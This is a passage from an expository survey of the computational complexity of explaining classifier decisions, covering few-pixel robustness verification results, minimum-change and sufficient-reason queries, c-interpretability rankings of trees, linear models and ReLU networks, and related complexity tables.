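*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to group the cases. It can require one of the changed pixels to be, say, pixel 17, and let the others lie anywhere. If the bounds show that changing pixel 17 and any four others can't flip the label, this settles about 15.5 billion sets of five. If the bounds are too loose, the program also fixes a second pixel and tries again. Before it starts, it tests a sample of cases to estimate which grouping will be fastest.

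The tests covered 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons. They ran on four graphics processors with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. The table uses these results and counts pairs of a network and an image that the network classifies correctly. The known flips come from a fast attack program and from several exact tools.

| Pixels that may change | Pairs | Flip known | Flip ruled out | Undecided |
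|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,076 | 122 | 952 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,058 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,058 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 1,058 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

For changes of up to four pixels, the upper and lower bounds together settle almost every case, but at six pixels they leave more than a quarter undecided. If the verifier proves that changing five pixels cannot flip the prediction and another program finds a flip with six, the minimum is exactly six. Deng and colleagues show several images whose minimum they determined this way. Successful proofs for five pixels took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. For the largest network, verification was feasible only with three pixels, and eight of nine proofs succeeded, taking 13 minutes on average.

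Over all four budgets, Gurobi completed 1,245 of 1,817 proofs for the fully connected networks when given the whole problem as one integer program, while the new method completed 1,599. Gurobi completed none for the convolutional networks.

At five pixels, the new method completed 641 proofs and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's completed 375, but part of this lead came from using the hardware better. When Deng and colleagues turned off parallel processing and reran the harder tests, the totals were 432 and 352. The new method then had no clear advantage on most of the convolutional networks.

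Deng and colleagues left another tool, auto_LiRPA, out of the comparison because it certified some images for which other programs had already found a flip within the budget. The underlying method is sound, but the implementation was written for inputs between 0 and 1, and some of the networks use rescaled inputs. A known flip is therefore also a quick way to test any claimed lower bound.

### Which models are easier or harder?

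A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle it. At six pixels, Deng and colleagues' method completed 89% of the proofs for a convolutional network with 3,604 neurons but only 22% for a fully connected network with 1,000.

Training strongly affects what a solver can handle. Retraining that smaller network to resist few-pixel changes raised the share from 22% to 48%. Kantchelian and colleagues saw the opposite with boosted trees, where similar training made the search too long to finish. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Resistant models leave a wider margin, so it is easier to prove that no change within a small fixed budget flips the prediction. But their minimum change is larger, so a solver that has to find the exact minimum must first rule out many more smaller changes.

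A network's structure affects which shortcuts work. A unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so the linear function tends to involve few pixels. Even a small budget can then worsen the bound almost as much as changing the whole image. Fixing one pixel barely helps in that case, so the program nearly always falls back on covering sets.

For forests, the type of voting makes a large practical difference, although MCR is NP-complete with either type. The features matter too. Spambase was the slowest data set for constraint programming, and it has 57 numerical features, each of which can have many thresholds. Students Performance was the fastest, and 13 of its 30 features are yes/no. The vertex cover forests need only yes/no features and tiny trees, but they are hard because they have many interlocking requirements. Trees trained on the same data tend to agree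 with each other, so a change that flips one tree's vote often flips others. This may be why ordinary forests are so much easier, but none of these experiments tests it.

To find patterns in their results, Khouna and colleagues fitted a small decision diagram that predicts the fastest solver from properties such as the voting type and the number of thresholds. It was right in 88% of the cases it was fitted to, but it doesn't predict how long that solver will take or whether it will finish. The experiments with few-pixel verifiers don't extend to language models, where the corresponding task is to find the fewest words whose replacement changes the output. Deng and colleagues leave that task to future work.

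## Does a cheaper answer make a model more interpretable?

People often call decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks black boxes, but there is no agreed definition of interpretability that would let anyone prove this ranking. Barceló and colleagues propose ranking classes of models by the computational complexity of answering queries about them. For a given query, a class C₁ is strictly more *c-interpretable* (the "c" stands for complexity) than a class C₂ if the query on C₁ is in a complexity class K₁, the query on C₂ is hard for a class K₂, and K₂ strictly contains K₁. For MCR, K₁ is P and K₂ is NP, so the ranking assumes that P ≠ NP.

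This definition ranks free decision diagrams (and therefore decision trees) and linear models above ReLU networks for MCR. It does not separate trees from linear models, because MCR takes polynomial time for both. Rule lists and random forests rank the same as networks, although a person can read them. With the finer parameterized classes, shallow networks also rank above much deeper ones.

Networks can't be easier to query than trees or linear models, whatever the query, because we can quickly rewrite any tree or linear model as an equivalent network. A fast method for networks would therefore also work for trees and linear models. The hardness proof for MCR shows that networks are strictly harder for that query, unless P = NP.

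### Why sufficient reasons cost more

Barceló and colleagues apply the definition to sufficient reasons and to counting as well.

| Query | Free diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCR | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete, even for trees | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
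| How many completions get the label 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(#P is the class of problems that count the pieces of evidence for a yes-answer, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula.)

A single instance with the other label proves that a flip is possible. A set of the instance's feature values is a sufficient reason if every completion, meaning every way of filling in the other features, keeps the label. One completion can refute this, but confirming it may require checking them all. For networks, this check is already hard, and finding a smallest sufficient reason adds a search over sets. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that every completion keeps the label. Questions of the form "is there … such that for every …" make up Σ₂ᵖ, the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP.

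For linear models, both queries can be answered from the same list of features, sorted by how far flipping each one moves the sum toward the other label. In the hollyhock classifier at 0000, flipping features 1 to 4 raises the sum by 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a rise of 5 changes the label. The greedy method for MCR flips features from the top of this list until the label changes. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we instead hold features fixed from the top until flipping all the others can't raise the sum by 5. With feature 1 fixed, the others can raise it by at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so {1} is a smallest sufficient reason.

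Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a tree, because we only have to check whether any leaf with the other label has a path that agrees with x on all the held features. Choosing which features to hold is hard. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a reduction from a problem on directed graphs, but vertex cover gives a shorter proof. Each vertex gets a feature and each edge gets a switch, and every feature and switch is off in x. The tree tests the switches in turn, and at the first one that is on, it tests the features for the two ends of that edge. It returns 1 only if both are on.

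Reaching a leaf labelled 1 from x requires changing three features, a switch and the two ends of its edge. The minimum change is therefore 3 for every graph that has an edge. A sufficient reason must block all of these leaves, so it fixes either the switch or one of the ends for each edge. Fixing an end blocks at least as many leaves as fixing the switch, so the smallest sufficient reason is the same size as the smallest vertex cover, which is two for the triangle.

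### How each kind of explanation determines the other

The same relationship holds for every classifier. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. The result is derived from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

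For 0000, we have already gone from the sufficient reasons {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} to the contrastive sets {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. To go back, we pick one feature from each contrastive set:

- Feature 1 is in both, which gives {1}.
- Feature 2 from the first set and 3 from the second give {2, 3}.
- Feature 2 from the first set and 4 from the second give {2, 4}.

All other choices contain feature 1 and another feature, so they are not subset-minimal.

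Suppose a set of features H shares a feature with every contrastive set. Then no contrastive set lies entirely outside H, so changing the features outside H can't flip the label, and H is a sufficient reason. If H shares no feature with some contrastive set, changing the features in that set can flip the label while everything in H stays fixed, so H is not a sufficient reason.

The answer to MCR is the smallest set in the list of contrastive sets, whereas the answer to the other query is the smallest set that shares at least one feature with every set in the list. The two sizes can differ greatly. If a classifier returns 1 when any of n features is present, changing one feature is enough to flip its prediction for the all-zero instance, but the only sufficient reason for that prediction contains all n features.

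A decision tree has at most one subset-minimal contrastive set per leaf, but there can be far more sufficient reasons, which are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. For example, 20 non-overlapping contrastive sets of two features each have 2^20 minimal hitting sets. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* describes an image of a handwritten digit for which a tree's decision has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which differ on many pixels.

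The duality also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive sets and solving the hitting set problem with a MaxSAT or integer-programming solver is often faster than searching for a minimum sufficient reason directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states another consequence of the duality, that a feature occurs in some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some subset-minimal contrastive set. We can therefore use whichever list is easier to compute to find out whether a feature played any part in a decision.

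### A different ranking for each query

Smallest sufficient reasons are easier to compute for linear models than for trees, but counting is easier for trees, so c-interpretability doesn't rank either model above the other overall. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on the chosen queries, and describe finding a definition that avoids this as a challenging problem for future research.

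One response is to compare models on many queries at once. Audemard and colleagues measure the "computational intelligibility" of a family of classifiers by the set of queries that it can answer in polynomial time. They use nine:

- find the nearest instances with the other label;
- find a subset-minimal sufficient reason;
- find an instance with the same label that keeps as few of x's present features as possible and adds none;
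- count the instances with a given label;
- list those instances;
- check whether a label requires or forbids a combination of feature values;
- check whether a feature is irrelevant to a label;
- check whether switching a feature on can ever cost an instance its label;
- find the distance to the farthest instance with the same label.

All nine questions can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P = NP, none of them can be for DNF formulas, rule lists, random forests, boosted trees or two types of neural network.

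However, the perfect score for trees depends on the list of queries, which omits smallest sufficient reasons. The scoring is also coarse, since DNF formulas fail the nearest-instance query even though only one direction, from label 1 to label 0, is hard. Linear models are absent because the study covers only families that can represent every yes/no classifier. Audemard and colleagues point out that such families can require exponentially many training examples, and recommend studying more restricted ones.

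The ranking can also reverse when a query concerns the whole model instead of one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare the local and global versions of several queries. They call a set of features a global sufficient reason if knowing their values determines the prediction for every instance.

| Query | Free diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
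|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason, one instance | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, all instances | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is feature i in no minimal sufficient reason, one instance | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is feature i in no minimal sufficient reason, any instance | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
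| Is feature i in every sufficient reason, one instance | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Is feature i in every sufficient reason, all instances | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

(Π₂ᵖ contains the same questions as Σ₂ᵖ with yes and no exchanged.)

The global version is easier for diagrams and networks because there is only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of the features that affect the prediction for at least one instance, which for the hollyhock classifier are all four. The greedy procedure therefore finds the smallest set whatever order it considers the features in. For a tree, we can test whether a feature matters by looking for two leaves with different labels whose paths conflict only on that feature.

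For a linear model, testing whether a feature matters at all can amount to solving a subset sum problem. Suppose four features add 4, 7, 9 and 1 points, and the model returns 1 when the total is at least 14. The one-point feature matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 13, as 4 and 9 do. So linear models rank above trees for explaining one decision by a smallest sufficient reason, but below them for finding which features matter at all.

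Bassan, Amir and Katz sometimes write "decision trees" where their results concern free diagrams. For a plain tree, we can check in polynomial time whether a feature is absent from every minimal sufficient reason for one instance, because the duality lets us check the list of contrastive sets instead. The problem in the third row is hard because branches in a free diagram can merge.

The last two rows are directly related to MCR. A feature is in every sufficient reason for x exactly when flipping it alone changes the label. Solving MCR with k = 1 therefore determines whether any such feature exists.

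For additive models, the ranking also depends on the features' possible values, as the earlier comparison of splines and single-input neural networks showed. *Additive Models Explained* finds no such dependence for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks.

### Guarantees that hold with some probability

An ordinary contrastive set needs only one combination of new values that flips the label, even if a million others do not. *Unifying Formal Explanations* also considers a probabilistic version. A set S is a δ-contrastive reason for x if the label changes with probability at least δ when the features in S take random values and the others stay fixed. (The paper says that δ = 1 gives back the ordinary definitions. This is true for sufficient reasons, but an ordinary contrastive set only needs a probability above 0.)

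With this definition, adding a feature to a set S can lower the probability that the label changes. For example, suppose each feature in S is present with probability ½. If S = {1, 2}, the hollyhock 1101 keeps its label only when both features are present, so the label changes with probability 3/4. Adding feature 3 lowers this probability to 5/8, because large flowers can make up for the loss of heart-shaped leaves. The usual greedy procedure relies on added features never lowering the probability, so it may stop at a set that is not subset-minimal. For networks and tree ensembles, finding a subset-minimal δ-contrastive reason for one instance is NP-hard even when the random values come from a fixed data set.

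The global version averages the probability over random instances, which makes the problem easier. The paper proves that this average never falls when we add a feature. If the features are statistically independent, the average also has diminishing returns. In the hollyhock example, with all instances equally likely, feature 1 alone gives an average of 10/32 and feature 2 alone gives 6/32, but including feature 2 after feature 1 adds only 3/32.

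With a fixed data set of N records, greedily dropping features one at a time finds a subset-minimal global set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Adding the most useful feature at each step finds a set within a factor of order ln N of the smallest, but this also requires the features to be independent, and in real records they seldom are. For a single instance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP. However, the global set only identifies features that affect predictions on average, and a refused applicant needs to know what would change her own prediction.

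### Hard cases may be rare

C-interpretability compares whole classes of models by their worst cases, but trained models are often much easier than the worst case, as the solver experiments with random forests showed. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* also reports efficiently computing all the shortest ways to flip a decision on every data set tested. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for parameters that better predict difficulty in practice.

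Their own results on counting show how a finer analysis can distinguish models in the same complexity class. Counting completions is #P-complete for both linear models and networks. But if a linear model has small whole-number weights, a table of how many combinations reach each total gives the count in polynomial time. For arbitrary weights, a polynomial-time method can get within any chosen percentage of the true count. Neither is possible for networks under standard assumptions, because even networks with small weights can represent any CNF formula, and an approximate count would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

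Still, a polynomial-time method guarantees a bound on running time for every model in the class, including models not yet trained, which good results on ten data sets cannot do. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver could no longer handle their boosted model once it was retrained.

### Cheap because the description is long

Complexity theory measures running time against the size of the model's description, so a class can rank as highly interpretable because its descriptions are enormous. Complete tables are again the extreme case. A table has as many rows as there are sets of features, so checking every set against every row takes time quadratic in the size of the table, and we can find a smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. Under the definition, this makes tables strictly more c-interpretable than decision trees for this query. Yet a table for only 20 features has more than a million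 rows, too many for anyone to comprehend.

Decision trees have a milder version of the same difficulty. For the classifier with 20 pairs of features, converting the small network into a huge tree may take longer than solving the original problem.

A fairer comparison would fix the function and compare how large each type of model must be to represent it. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) study which families of classifiers can be translated into which others in polynomial time and space. The families include decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and binary neural networks.

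This objection matters less when the function isn't fixed. A bank that wants to use a tree can train a small one directly instead of converting a network, and MCR will then require little computation in absolute terms. The bank may lose accuracy, which c-interpretability does not measure.

### Fast to compute, hard to use

An answer can be quick to compute and still be of little use to a person. Even a path read directly from a tree can mislead. At 0000, the hollyhock tree tests feature 2 and then feature 1, although the absence of feature 1 is enough to determine the prediction. Someone reading the path could wrongly conclude that the plant failed because it lacks both features. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) finds such redundant tests even in trees optimized to be small. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that they can give an explanation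 more concepts than a person can handle. Fast computation helps here, because a polynomial-time method can remove the redundant features from any path.

The smallest change also leaves out what the person has to keep the same. The plant 1101 stops being a hollyhock if it loses its heart-shaped leaves, provided it does not also grow large flowers. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) add this condition in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* by computing a sufficient reason for the altered instance. For 1001, the reason is {2, 3}. Feature 2 has changed, feature 3 must stay absent, and features 1 and 4 may vary freely. In their experiments on boosted trees and ReLU networks, these explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single instance.

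Testing whether people understand an explanation requires experiments with people. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites studies in which sufficient and contrastive explanations helped people predict a model's output better than additive importance scores did. These findings support the choice of queries, but they don't show that models whose queries take less computation to answer are easier to understand. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider human evaluations nearly impossible to standardize across types of model. They measure interpretability only among models of the same type, by counting a tree's nodes or a linear model's non-zero weights.

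Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well c-interpretability, a formal notion, agrees with folk wisdom about the subjective notion of interpretability. They do not claim that c-interpretability is the right definition.
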